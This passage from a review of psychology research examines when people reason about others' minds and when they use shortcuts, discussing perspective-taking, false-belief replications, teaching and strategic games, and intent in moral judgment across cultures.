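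These answers are useful examples of the shortcuts people take within mental-state reasoning, but they are weak evidence about when the reasoning happens. All the participants were asked about mental states, so they all had a demand to react to, and Roth and Marsella did not record response times. They acknowledge that a participant may have been reporting an opinion of her mother that she formed years ago. The experiment with unexpected questions is a better test of their hypothesis, because it compares people who had a reason to prepare with people who had none. Cohen and German's result means that the length of the wait matters even in that experiment.

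### Counting dots beside a figure

Another approach is to test whether someone else's view interferes with people's judgments when it is irrelevant. *Seeing it their way* (2010), by Dana Samson, Apperly and their colleagues, introduced the dot-counting task that Heyes later used to illustrate submentalizing. Participants judge how many dots the human figure can see on some trials, and how many they can see themselves on others. When the two numbers differ, participants are slower and make more mistakes, even when judging their own view. Samson and her colleagues took this to mean that people work out what the figure sees whether they want to or not.

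The arrow slowed people about as much as the figure did, which suggests that only attention is involved, but the arrow isn't a perfect control. People make arrows to tell others where to look, so an arrow may have some of the meaning of a pointing finger. Westra and colleagues also describe experiments that kept the human figure and gave it coloured goggles. In one, the figure's view interfered only when participants believed the goggles were transparent. Another team repeated the experiment and did not find this difference.

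Westra and colleagues instead replaced the figure with an unfamiliar object. They told some participants that it was an alien called Dax, which could see, and others that it was a mineral with one side that counted as its front. If people were taking the object's perspective, only the alien should have slowed them down.

In the experiment that compared the two, with 78 adults, a conflicting number of dots slowed participants' judgements of their own view by 56 milliseconds when the object was an alien and by 57 when it was a mineral. These figures include extra time for mistakes. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by about 91 to 1. To check that people hadn't confused the mineral with the alien, the researchers tested 39 others who had heard only about the mineral. The conflicting number slowed them too, by 44 milliseconds.

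The results up to this point support Heyes's explanation that an object with a front draws attention to one side. But participants had been switching between their own view and the object's, so they might have had trouble ignoring a view they had needed on the previous trial. In the final experiment, 56 adults judged only their own view. The slowdown fell to 10 milliseconds with the alien and zero with the mineral, and the analysis favoured "no effect" by about 67 to 1. The researchers had planned this experiment to detect an effect at least twice as large as those they had found earlier on the same kind of trial, so it might have missed a small one. Still, neither the belief that the object could see nor the fact that it had a front was enough to slow people noticeably.

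Experiments in other laboratories have found that human figures and arrows do slow people down even when they judge only their own view. Westra and colleagues suggest that people attend to an object's direction when it matters to them, because the object is familiar or because they have just needed its direction for the task. On this view, general attention determines when the effect occurs, and a process specific to other people's perspectives may or may not follow.

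In the experiment with 78 adults, participants' own view slowed their judgements about the alien's view by 115 milliseconds, about twice as much as the alien's view slowed judgements about their own view. This resembles the influence of people's own view in the director task. But the slowing was at least as large with the mineral, at 133 milliseconds, so people can find it hard to set their own view aside even when there is no other mind to consider.

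### A ball behind a screen

What someone believes is more complex than what they see. The most striking evidence that adults track beliefs automatically came from *The Social Sense* (Kovács, Téglás and Endress, 2010). Twenty-four adults watched films in which a ball rolled behind a screen and sometimes rolled out again and away. An animated character also watched but left for part of the film, so he and the participant could have different beliefs about whether the ball was still there. He then came back, the screen dropped, and participants pressed a button as soon as they saw a ball. The ball's presence was unrelated to what the participant or the character expected.

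Participants were faster when they expected the ball themselves. They were also faster when only the character expected it than when neither did, although his belief was no use to them. Kovács and her colleagues concluded that people automatically represent what others believe and that these beliefs affect them much as their own do.

Phillips and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, with 54, 72 and 24 adults in the analyses, and found the same difference each time. But people were also relatively slow when they and the character both expected the ball, which the theory doesn't predict. In general, people were slower when their expectation matched the character's than when it didn't, whether both expected the ball or neither did.

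An attention check turned out to explain the result. To make sure that participants were watching, the original experimenters had told them to press a separate button when the character left. The character left at different points in the film so that he would acquire different beliefs, and he left late in the versions where he ended up agreeing with the participant. People respond more slowly when they have just made another response, so the late button press slowed their reaction to the ball.

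Phillips and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the films at a time. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of the gap between agreement and disagreement, in milliseconds.

| Version of the film | Does the timing of the extra button press vary with the beliefs? | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original (three studies) | Yes | 175, 121 and 66 |
| A wall stops the character from ever seeing the ball | Yes | 109 |
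| No character; a lamp comes on when he would have left | Yes | 86 |
| Character present, no extra press | No press | 22, not reliable |
| Participants press when he returns, always at the same time | No | 12, not reliable |
| Character present, but participants press for a lamp at unrelated times (two studies) | No | 5 and −33, neither reliable |

The gap appeared even without a character when the timing was uneven, and equalizing the timing removed it even when a character was present. In the last two studies, participants reacted to the ball about 10 to 12 milliseconds more slowly for each second the extra button press was delayed. However, when 175 people saw films both with and without the extra press, the gap shrank from 140 to 62 milliseconds without it but did not clearly disappear. The evidence that the button press caused most of the original effect is still very strong, because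 the researchers could produce the effect without a character whose beliefs participants might have tracked.

Phillips and colleagues removed the main evidence that adults compute false beliefs automatically, but they did not show that adults never do. At the time, they knew of only one other experiment that supported the idea in adults. They also leave open what the related experiment with infants shows, though they point out that its films also linked the character's beliefs to the order and timing of events.

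### Where people look before someone acts

Experimenters can record where people look just before a character reaches for an object, so participants don't have to answer questions or press buttons. A participant who expects the character to act on a false belief should glance at the box where the character wrongly thinks the object is. Much of the evidence for a fast belief-tracking system comes from such glances.

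Low and Watts (2013), in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, used them to test Apperly and Butterfill's prediction that the fast system can track where someone thinks an object is, but not what they think it is. They tested 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds and 20 university students. In the location test, a puppet moved a ball from one box to another while a woman had her back turned to answer the telephone. The identity test used a toy robot dog that was blue on one side and red on the other.

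1. In practice trials, participants learn that a man always reaches for the blue object.
2. The dog moves from the left box to the right box. The man sees its blue side and participants see its red side.
3. In a chamber that only participants can see into, the dog turns round twice, so they learn that it has two colours.
4. The dog moves back to the left box. This time the man sees its red side.

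The man has reason to think that there are two dogs and that the blue one is still in the right box, so he should reach there. An observer who tracks only where the man last saw each object would expect him to reach to the left, because there is just one dog and he saw it go left. Low and Watts found that participants in all three age groups did not allow for his mistake about identity in their anticipatory glances, but were much more flexible in their spoken answers.

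The philosopher Pierre Jacob disputes this interpretation in Cognition and Culture's *Another look at the two-systems model of mindreading*. He argues that participants also had to revise their own idea of the dog's colours, so the task was not a pure test of tracking someone else's belief. He has a similar objection to a later experiment with a picture that looked like a rabbit from one side and a duck from the other. Only 37% of adults first looked at the food that a man who saw a duck would pick up. Jacob argues that to say "bread", a participant only has to remember that ducks eat bread. To look at the bread, she also has to work out where it is in relation to the duck's head, in under two seconds. A single system could do worse at this harder task.

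The glances may not be reliable. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, Kulke (2018) used the original films to repeat four well-known tasks with 119 adults. Only Low and Watts's location test fully replicated. Performance on one task also did not predict performance on another, although it should if they all measured the same ability.

The failures were informative for one task, by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, in which a ball goes into one box, moves to a second, and then leaves the scene. When the woman in the film had missed only the ball's removal, adults looked mostly at the second box, where she would think the ball was. When she had missed both the move and the removal, they still looked mostly at the second box, although she should have expected the ball in the first. Adults would produce both results if they looked at the last box the ball had been in, without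 considering her belief.

Kulke's team then examined the one task that had worked. In the practice trials, the object had always been on the side that would later be correct, and the woman turned towards that side just before the test. When the team changed the practice trials, and then also made the woman turn the other way, people no longer looked reliably at the correct side. The cues may have guided people's eyes, but the experiment was too small to prove it. Each version had fewer than 21 people in this analysis, and the differences between versions were not statistically reliable. If the cues did guide people's eyes, the blind spot also becomes harder to interpret, because Low and Watts's argument depends on people successfully tracking beliefs in the location test.

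Other replications have had mixed results. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) repeated Southgate's task with 115 adults and 78 two-year-olds. Of the 54 adults who qualified for analysis, 36 looked first at the correct door, which is better than chance. Only 17 of the children qualified, and 6 of them looked at the correct door. Most of the other children had failed to anticipate the woman's reach in the practice trials, when she had no false belief. Two of the original researchers then took part in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), which tested 160 toddlers. It found no evidence that they anticipated the woman's actions, so it could not show whether they would take her beliefs into account.

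The ManyBabies 2 collaboration therefore began with a simpler test. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or didn't know where the other character was hiding. Adults looked towards the hiding place when the chaser knew, but showed no such preference when he didn't. Nobody had told them to keep track of what he knew, so this is the best evidence so far that adults do so spontaneously.

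Toddlers followed the chaser's goal, but their looking did not differ in the predicted way between a knowledgeable and an ignorant chaser. Zimmer, who took part in the project, reports in her doctoral thesis that they looked towards the real hiding place in both cases, and even more when the chaser was ignorant. She thinks the films may partly explain this, because the two versions differed in timing or were too demanding. The result does not establish that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance, but it also does not support the idea that they track false beliefs, which should be harder.

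Noticing that someone lacks information is less demanding than working out what he falsely believes instead. This distinction also helps explain the wider evidence. *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies* compared tests of "factive" states, such as knowledge, which can only be of something true, with tests of states such as belief, which can be false. It found that the evidence that held up came largely from tests of factive states. A friend watching Sally might therefore notice without trying that she missed the marble being moved, but still have to stop and think before expecting her to go to the basket.

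## Experiments that identify which strategy a person is using

Reaction times and glances rarely show which strategy a particular person used, because researchers average them over many people and a slow answer can have several causes. Some psychologists therefore study people's choices instead. They design tasks in which a heuristic and mental-state reasoning lead to different choices, write each strategy as a mathematical model, and find which model best predicts each person's choices.

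### How a choice can reveal a strategy

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching game that members of the team first designed for people. A student moves from the top of a network of circles to the bottom, collecting the points in each circle she passes through. She knows only some of the links between circles and takes the best route she can find with them. The teacher sees the whole network and the route she took, and may reveal one link. The teacher should choose the link that would help her most if she set off again.

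In a small made-up network, the student can go from the start to A (4 points) or B (1 point). A leads to C (1 point) or D (4 points), and B leads only to E (9 points). She walks through A to C and collects 5 points.

A teacher who uses the reward heuristic adds up the points at the two ends of each link and reveals the link with the largest sum, without considering what the student knows. A teacher who uses inverse planning works out what the student didn't know from the route she took. She can't know the link from A to D, because she would have used it and scored 8. She can't know both links on the route through B, because that route is worth 10. She may know only the first of these two links, only the second, or neither, and these possibilities are equally likely if she had an even chance of knowing each link. Revealing the link from B to E would then help her only if she already knows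 the link to B, and the chance of that is one in three.

| Link to reveal | Points at its two ends | Student's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 4 | 0 |
| Start to B | 1 | 1.7 |
| A to C | 5 | 0 |
| A to D | 8 | 3 |
| B to E | 10 | 1.7 |

This item is diagnostic because the two strategies give different answers. The heuristic favours B to E, and inverse planning favours A to D. If E were worth 2 points instead of 9, both would favour A to D, and the teacher's choice would not show which strategy he had used.

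People aren't perfectly consistent, so each model gives every link a probability:

P(link) = exp(β × score of that link) / sum of exp(β × score) over all links

The score is the number in the relevant column of the table. The parameter β measures how closely the teacher follows the scores. When β is 0, he picks at random. When β is 1, a teacher using inverse planning reveals A to D with probability 0.61, and one using the heuristic does so with probability 0.12. A single choice of A to D is about five times as likely under inverse planning, which is weak evidence. After four choices with the same odds, the ratio is over 700.

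In practice, researchers fit β to each person. Harootonian and colleagues then compare the models by their BIC (Bayesian Information Criterion):

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here L is the probability the model gives to all of the person's choices, n is the number of choices and k is the number of fitted parameters. A lower BIC is better. With 40 choices, each extra parameter adds 3.7 to the BIC, so a more flexible model scores better only if its improvement in fit outweighs that penalty.

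Comparing models can identify only the best of those the researchers included. A teacher might remember that the student knows only some of the links, but infer nothing from her choosing this route over a better one. He would also reveal A to D in the example, because its expected gain would be about 1.1 points, against 0.9 for B to E. Researchers need other networks to distinguish him from a teacher who reasons backwards from the student's choice. Harootonian and colleagues included a model of the teacher who infers nothing from the choice, and also models of people who treat the network as a puzzle and look for the most valuable routes without considering a student.

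### Teaching by reasoning and teaching by rule

*Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* reports three experiments with this game. In Experiment 1, each person taught on 20 networks and their mirror images, with a new student every time and no feedback on whether the advice had helped. Their scores fell into two clusters, so an overall average would have described few of them. The higher scorers' choices were consistent with inverse planning, and the lower scorers' with simple heuristics. Performance hardly changed over the 40 trials.

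The gap between the clusters is less independent of the inverse-planning model than it looks. The researchers used the model to calculate each choice's expected gain and the largest gain available, then divided the first by the second. In the example above, revealing B to E would score 1.7 / 3, or about 0.56. People with high scores were therefore bound to resemble the model. Comparing their choices link by link against the rival models gives better evidence that they used something like inverse planning.

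The low scorers probably realised that the student lacked information. They had been told that she did not know every path and was doing her best with those she knew, and they had been shown examples of good and bad advice. Some people still chose links by the size of the numbers, even though they had good reason to think about the student's knowledge.

The other two experiments tried to change people's strategies. *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the work, had found that teachers blended general rules with reasoning about the particular student, and that strategies could shift without explicit feedback. Experiment 2 tested whether people adapt to their environment. Experiment 3 included the same comparison and added a helping task. Its participants practised on one of two kinds of network. In congruent networks, the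 reward heuristic picked the same link as inverse planning, while in incongruent networks it picked a much worse one. Everyone then took the same test, on networks where the heuristic failed.

Among people who had no help, those who had practised on congruent networks relied more on the heuristic and taught worse in the test than those who had practised on incongruent ones. Another group had to mark three links that the student probably did not know before each practice trial. They taught better than people without help, both in practice and in the test, when they no longer had to mark anything. A further group instead marked the three links attached to the largest numbers. Their teaching moved towards the heuristic and in some cases got worse. In both marking groups, the type of network people had practised on made no difference.

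The control group, which marked large numbers, did a similar amount of extra work. The content of the helping task therefore mattered, because extra practice or closer attention to the network can't explain why the other group improved.

It is harder to say whether the task helped by saving effort. It may have during practice, because people who had just marked what the student didn't know had already done half the reasoning. But they still taught better in the test, where they had to do all of it themselves, so they may have learned a technique. When Harootonian and colleagues later gave the game to language models, with instructions adapted from the human version, the helping task included short explanations of inverse planning, such as that a student who had known about a better link would have taken it. If people received similar explanations, the experiment shows that at least some of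 those who teach by rule can reason about the student after a little help, but not that they had been avoiding the effort until then.

### Belief neglect

In the teaching game, a teacher who ignores the gap in the learner's knowledge gives worse advice. Much everyday prediction, however, can succeed without considering what the other person believes. If a man goes to the office kitchen for coffee at ten every morning, a colleague who expects to find him there at ten will nearly always be right. She needs to consider his beliefs only on unusual days, such as when someone has wrongly told him that the coffee machine is broken.

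*Belief Neglect*, by Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman, examines when people do the full inference and when they use an approximation. Participants ignored other agents' beliefs when they could predict the agents' behaviour without considering them, and this seemed to be the default. They became sensitive to beliefs only after training on a task that required inferring them. The researchers conclude that people can adapt how much mental effort they give to social reasoning.

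These participants made no mistake in ignoring a belief that made no difference, unlike people in the director task, who reached for an object that the director could not have meant. It is more surprising that they started with the shortcut and needed a reason to give it up, because a common view holds that adults routinely reason about what others think and fall back on shortcuts when they are tired or busy.

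The result is only about beliefs. Someone who expects the man to be in the kitchen because he likes coffee has still thought about what the man wants.

The training may have worked in at least three ways. It may have convinced people that thinking about beliefs was worth the effort. It may have made them notice beliefs they had overlooked. Or they may have learned from it what the experimenters were interested in, much as an unexpected question about a belief can prompt someone to work it out. All three explanations are compatible with people having had the capacity from the start, but only the first involves weighing effort against benefit.

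### Deciding whether to watch someone

In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, players move a character across a grid towards a treasure chest. A coloured barrier may block the way, and to pass it they need an amulet that only one of several wizards holds. They can go from wizard to wizard, losing 3 points per step and 5 points per enquiry, or they can learn from another character by standing still and watching it take a step, which loses them 1 point. Players receive a bonus payment for the points they have left.

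Watching is cheap, but it helps only if the other character's route gives away which wizard has the amulet. The study's Rational Mentalizing model compares the cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching first:

expected cost of watching = sum of p × (steps watched × 1 point + cost of the player's plan afterwards)

The sum runs over hypotheses about what the other character wants and believes, and p is the probability of each. The model infers these probabilities by inverse planning from the steps the character has taken so far.

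Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player loses 36 points if she acts now, and one point for each step she spends watching another character. If the character is going to the right wizard, she will learn which wizard that is after four steps and then lose 24 more points, for a total of 28. If the character is going to a chest with no barrier in front of it, she will watch for six steps, learn nothing, and still lose 36 points when she acts, for a total of 42. If she thinks the two goals are equally likely, she can expect to lose 35 points on average by watching, so she should watch. If she thinks the wizard is only 40% likely, the average rises to 36.4, so she should act now. Her best choice depends on her guess about the character's goal, even when the points at stake stay the same.

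The researchers recruited 321 people for four separate experiments and analysed the results of 298, excluding those with unusually low scores. Each person played ten maps. Experiment 1 had one chest and one other character, an expert who knew which wizard to visit. Experiment 2 added two more chests, so players could no longer be sure what the expert wanted. The table shows how closely four models' predictions of how much people would watch correlated with how much they did watch, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

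| Model | Infers goals and beliefs? | Weighs costs? | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Mentalizing | Yes | Yes | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Rational Observer | No | Yes | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Mentalizing Observer | Yes | No | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Naive Observer | No | No | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The researchers set the models' parameters in advance rather than fitting them to people's behaviour, which makes the match more impressive. Weighing costs alone matched people better than inferring goals and beliefs alone. The Mentalizing Observer kept watching for as long as there was something to learn, even when the wizards were so close that a person would have gone to ask them.

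In Experiment 3, players chose between two experts, and in Experiment 4, they chose between an expert and a novice. The novice did not know which wizard had the amulet and tried the nearest one first. Players could not see whether a wizard had handed it over, but they could work it out from where the novice went next. On a map with few wizards, players could soon work out who had the amulet this way, and they watched the novice. On a map with many wizards, the novice's move ruled out only one wizard, and players watched the expert instead. Someone following the rule "copy the expert" would have watched the expert on both maps.

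In all four experiments, people watched more than the model prescribed, and they also moved more. The gap was concentrated on maps where the model ignored one of the characters and people still glanced at it occasionally. The researchers suggest that players may have been curious, or may have been hedging because they were unsure of their own inferences. Another possibility, which the experiments did not test, is that players watched to save themselves the effort of predicting what they would see. The model simulates without effort what each further step of watching would probably show, but a person who finds that tiring can give up one point and look. If players did this, some of the extra watching was a substitute for mental-state reasoning.

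The study can be good evidence about a different choice from the one in the teaching game. The Rational Mentalizing model includes no choice about whether to reason about minds, because that reasoning is needed to calculate whether watching is worthwhile. Its success suggests that people think about others' goals when they decide whom to learn from, but doesn't show when they would skip that thinking to save effort. The researchers also tested the models against how the group's watching varied from map to map, rather than sorting individual players by strategy. If the players were as divided as the teachers in Harootonian's first experiment, this comparison could have missed it.

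### How many layers people use

In a strategic game, a player has to predict people who may be trying to predict her. Researchers describe the depth of this reasoning, called recursive depth, in levels. A level-0 player doesn't consider the other players' reasoning. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players.

The standard example is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

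- Level 0 picks at random, so these players average 50.
- Level 1 expects an average of 50 and picks two-thirds of it, about 33.
- Level 2 expects everyone to pick 33 and picks about 22.

A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. As k increases, the guess shrinks towards 0, the only guess that nobody would want to change if everyone made it.

Most people stop long before that. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game for *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), first guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, fitted a related model to many games and found that an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning described the data well.

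A player who makes a shallow guess may still be capable of deeper reasoning. If the average guess is 37, the winning number is about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would lose to one who stopped at 22. Someone who picks 22 may be unable to go further, or she may think that everyone else will stop at 33. We can't tell which from the guess alone. A guess of 33 is also weak evidence of thinking about other minds, because a level-1 player treats the others as if they picked at random and can get to 33 by arithmetic. A player has to represent other people as reasoning only from level 2 upward.

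Changing the opponent helps distinguish what people can do from what they think the game requires. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, scanned people's brains while they played interactive strategic games, and found that most could adapt their strategies as their opponents became more or less sophisticated. So the depth of reasoning a player shows in one game is not a fixed trait.

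In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), the economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta varied players' opponents and the reward for outwitting them. Players tended to reason more deeply when the reward was larger and when they thought their opponent was more sophisticated, which fits the idea that people think further when they expect to gain more from it. But the two influences are hard to separate, because a player who sees that the reward has risen for both sides may also expect her opponent to think harder.

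People seem to manage many more layers when they follow a story. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading* (2015), O'Grady and colleagues tested people on stories in which one character had thoughts about another's thoughts, and so on. Participants coped with up to seven layers, apparently more easily when actors played the scene than when someone described it. In the guessing game, people have only a number and a crowd of strangers to reason about, without the faces, motives and plot that a scene provides.

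Wilson, Apperly and colleagues doubted that people had kept track of so many layers. In *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* (2023), they argued that flaws in the earlier tasks had inflated people's scores, and they wrote revised versions. At five layers, people were mostly right on the original tasks but mostly wrong on the revised ones. People did better when the researchers offered large payments, unlimited time and a strategy for solving the problem. People may well find recursion easier in natural scenes, but the seven-layer figure is probably due in part to questions they could answer without tracking all seven layers.

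### Calculation or habit

In all of these experiments, people changed strategy in ways that suited the situation. Many of the researchers describe this as adaptive. People could be weighing the gain in accuracy against the effort and reasoning when it is worth it, but the same pattern could arise without any weighing. A person might have learned that numbers are a good guide in one setting and beliefs in another, as a driver learns to slow down near schools without estimating the risk each time.

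The two accounts make different predictions about people with different histories who face the same problem. If people work out afresh whether to reason, only the current problem should matter, whereas if they go by habit, their past should matter too. In Experiment 3 of the teaching study, everyone without help took the same test on the same networks, and those who had practised where the heuristic worked taught worse. Training also made the difference in *Belief Neglect*. Both results suggest that people carry a strategy over from earlier trials.

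The simplest kind of habit, repeating whatever was rewarded, doesn't explain the results either, because the teachers never learned whether their advice had worked. They must have judged for themselves how good their choices were, perhaps by noticing on incongruent networks that the link with the biggest numbers wouldn't help the student. A teacher who noticed this a few times could reasonably conclude that the shortcut was unreliable here, while one who had seen only congruent networks could reasonably conclude that it was reliable and would then be slow to notice when the networks changed. On this reading, people compare strategies occasionally and then rely on the answer, which would also save them the effort of deciding on every trial whether to think.

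The watching game gives the best support for something closer to fresh calculation. No two of a player's ten maps had a similar structure, so players had little chance to learn habits. They still watched for a few steps on one map and not at all on another, and changed whom they watched. However, they might have used a rule of thumb such as "don't bother watching if the wizards are close". The three rival models were the full model with parts removed, and none was a serious attempt at a good rule of thumb. The game also shows only that players weighed points well, not that they weighed mental effort.

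A stronger test would combine the two designs. Some people would practise where the heuristic works and others where it fails. Everyone would then face the same new problems without feedback, and would be told the reward for good advice before each one. If people calculate, a higher reward should make both groups reason more from the first problem onward. If they rely on habit, each group should keep teaching the way it did in practice, whatever the reward.

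## Moral judgment and differences between cultures

Players in the teaching game gave worse advice when they ignored what the student knew. In moral judgment, though, people can have good reasons to ignore what someone was thinking, even when they know it. Suppose a man knocks a colleague's laptop off her desk. She could try to find out whether he meant to, was careless or couldn't have seen it, or she could just ask him to pay for it.

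In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review research on when people take such differences into account. They argue that people consider a wrongdoer's mental states when the expected benefits, such as a more accurate judgment or better future cooperation, outweigh the drawbacks. This adds social drawbacks to the earlier comparison of accuracy with effort. For example, a woman who makes excuses for someone her friends despise may lose their trust, even if the excuses took little thought.

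Kupfer and colleagues distinguish how much people try to find out about a wrongdoer's mental states from how much weight they give to what they find. In one American experiment they cite, learning that a wrong had been accidental or done for a good reason reduced strong political partisans' blame less when the wrongdoer was on the other side. The partisans had the same information in both cases but gave it less weight when judging an opponent. The distinction matters because a person who works out what someone intended and then disregards it has saved no effort. Most experiments on moral judgment tell participants what the wrongdoer intended, so they mainly measure weight.

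### Wrongness and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that people judged how wrong an act was mainly by whether the person had wanted to cause harm and believed that harm would follow. Whether harm had actually occurred mattered much more when they judged blame and punishment. If Cushman is right, people will think that two equally reckless drivers acted about equally wrongly, but if only one hits a pedestrian, they will want to punish that driver more severely.

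Cushman explains this with two processes, one that assesses what a person intended and believed and another that traces who caused the harm. Judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the first process, while blame and punishment depend on both. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found a similar split in children, who started to consider intent in judging how naughty someone was before they considered it in deciding on a punishment. Kupfer and colleagues put the first change at age four or five, when children typically start to pass false-belief tasks, and the second at about seven. But younger children often judge by outcomes even when they understand the intention, so an inability to understand intentions can't be the whole explanation.

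Effort doesn't explain the difference between adults' judgments of wrongness and punishment either, because learning what the driver intended takes the same effort for both. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the judgments have different purposes. People judge wrongness partly to decide whom to trust, which requires knowing what someone intended. They punish partly to deter, and a punishment can deter people from causing harm whatever their intentions. This is plausible, but it explains results that were already known. A direct test would vary how much people gain from deterring harm and measure whether they give intentions less weight when they gain more.

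### Judging accidents while distracted

*A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations* (Buon, Jacob and colleagues, 2013) tested whether it takes effort to judge people by their intentions. Adults watched cartoons in which one character hurt another on purpose, hurt another by accident, or did nothing while the victim hurt himself. Some participants also had to repeat speech aloud as they heard it, which left them little attention for the cartoons. Undistracted participants were lenient towards the character who caused harm by accident, but distracted participants judged him harshly because they gave the harm more weight than his harmless intention.

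Kupfer and colleagues found that distraction did not impair people's recognition of intentions any more than their recognition of who had caused the harm. They conclude that distracted people can still tell an accident from a deliberate act, but judge the accident more harshly than they would if they were not distracted.

*The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent-Based Moral Judgment* (Martin, Buon and Cushman, 2021) found that distraction made people judge accidents as more wrong but did not change their judgments of failed attempts to harm someone. If distracted people simply ignored intentions, they should also have become more lenient towards failed attempts, in which the intention is bad but nobody gets hurt. Forgiving an accident therefore seems to be the difficult part, because people have to hold back their reaction to the harm. Distraction did not make people think accidents deserved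 more punishment, perhaps because people already consider the outcome when they punish.

Kupfer and colleagues treat these experiments as evidence that inferring mental states takes effort. The experiments better support the narrower claim that it takes effort to let a good intention outweigh a bad outcome. According to the review, cartoons and short stories make intentions unusually clear. In real life, people have to infer them from ambiguous signs. Distraction may well interfere with that too, but these experiments did not test it.

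### Rules that leave out intent

Lawmakers can decide in advance that intentions won't count. Under strict liability, a court can hold people responsible for what they did or caused without proof of intent or knowledge. In the United States, this often applies to selling alcohol to minors. Under such a law, a shopkeeper who honestly mistook a 17-year-old for an adult is still guilty.

Kupfer and colleagues list several reasons that lawmakers and scholars give for strict liability. Gathering evidence about what every traffic offender was thinking would be expensive, and the fines are usually small. Strict liability also encourages people who sell alcohol or keep dangerous animals to take more care. The law more often requires proof of a guilty state of mind when a conviction could mean a long prison sentence. This is what we would expect if lawmakers weighed the expense of proving intent against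 the harm of getting it wrong, since a mistake harms the accused more when the sentence is long.

But high stakes can also be a reason to ignore intent. American law has always made the owner of a wild animal liable for injuries it causes, because the danger is so great. Whether high stakes should make a court examine intent more closely depends on which mistake is worse, punishing an innocent person or failing to prevent harm. Unless supporters of the cost-benefit account say which mistake they expect to matter more in a given case, the account can fit both laws that consider intent and laws that ignore it.

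A magistrate who applies a strict liability rule doesn't have to weigh costs and benefits, because the people who wrote the rule have already done so. Ordinary people seem to use similar rules. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes an experiment in which American adults with no legal training ignored intentions when judging breaches of laws with an arbitrary threshold, such as a speed limit, but not when judging reckless driving. Americans also tend to think that accident victims should receive compensation even if nobody meant any harm, so the owner of a damaged laptop can ask for money while accepting that the damage was an accident.

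### Intentions in ten societies

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared moral judgments in two Western communities and eight small-scale societies, which included hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. The 322 participants heard short stories about someone who hit another person, took another person's bag, poisoned a well or ate forbidden food. In some versions he acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others by accident or with a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and what others would think of him.

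Across all ten societies, the odds of a rating one point harsher were about 5 times as high when a person acted intentionally or had a motive. They were 20 times as high for theft, but only 1.5 times as high for eating forbidden food. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. They had no reliable overall effect in Yasawa, in Fiji, or among the Himba, herders in Namibia.

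A second set of vignettes gave different reasons for hitting someone. People in Yasawa, as elsewhere, accepted self-defence as an excuse. They also excused a man who hit someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. But they did not excuse a man who mistook a playful scuffle for a real fight and hit someone, although people in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa largely did. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society consider some reasons for action, but differ in which reasons they consider and how much.

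The excuses also differ in how much mental-state reasoning they require. A person can see that a man is under attack or that there is a fire, and may excuse him because of the situation without considering what he believes. The mistaken fight is a better test of mental-state reasoning, because only the man's false belief excuses him. The answers about self-defence are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that Yasawans considered the man's mind.

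The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, doubts that researchers can compare the ratings. Words such as "bad" and "on purpose" may not mean exactly the same thing everywhere. The theft in the vignette takes place among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another. He also notes that Yasawans rated all four acts equally mildly, and suggests that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because they gave different ratings when the man acted in self-defence. But in his reply to Sperber, Clark Barrett accepted that differences in how people understood the vignettes might explain some or even all of the variation.

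Barrett and Saxe use the same results to argue against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intentions. The effect of intent varied about as much between the four acts as between the ten societies, with variances of 0.25 and 0.26. They also cite a larger variance, 0.64, in how people in different societies judged the four acts. However, that figure measures how harshly people judged one act compared with another, such as theft compared with poisoning, regardless of intent. The variance in how the effect of intent on each act differed between societies is more relevant to their argument, and it was only 0.23. The results rule out a simple ranking, but they don't show that the kind of act matters more than the society.

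### Kinship and community norms

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) propose in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* that people give intentions less weight where kinship intensity is high, meaning that family ties organize much of social life. People in such societies may live in clans, marry their cousins or own land jointly with relatives. An anthropologist from each of the ten sites described these customs without knowing the hypothesis, and three coders used the descriptions to score kinship intensity.

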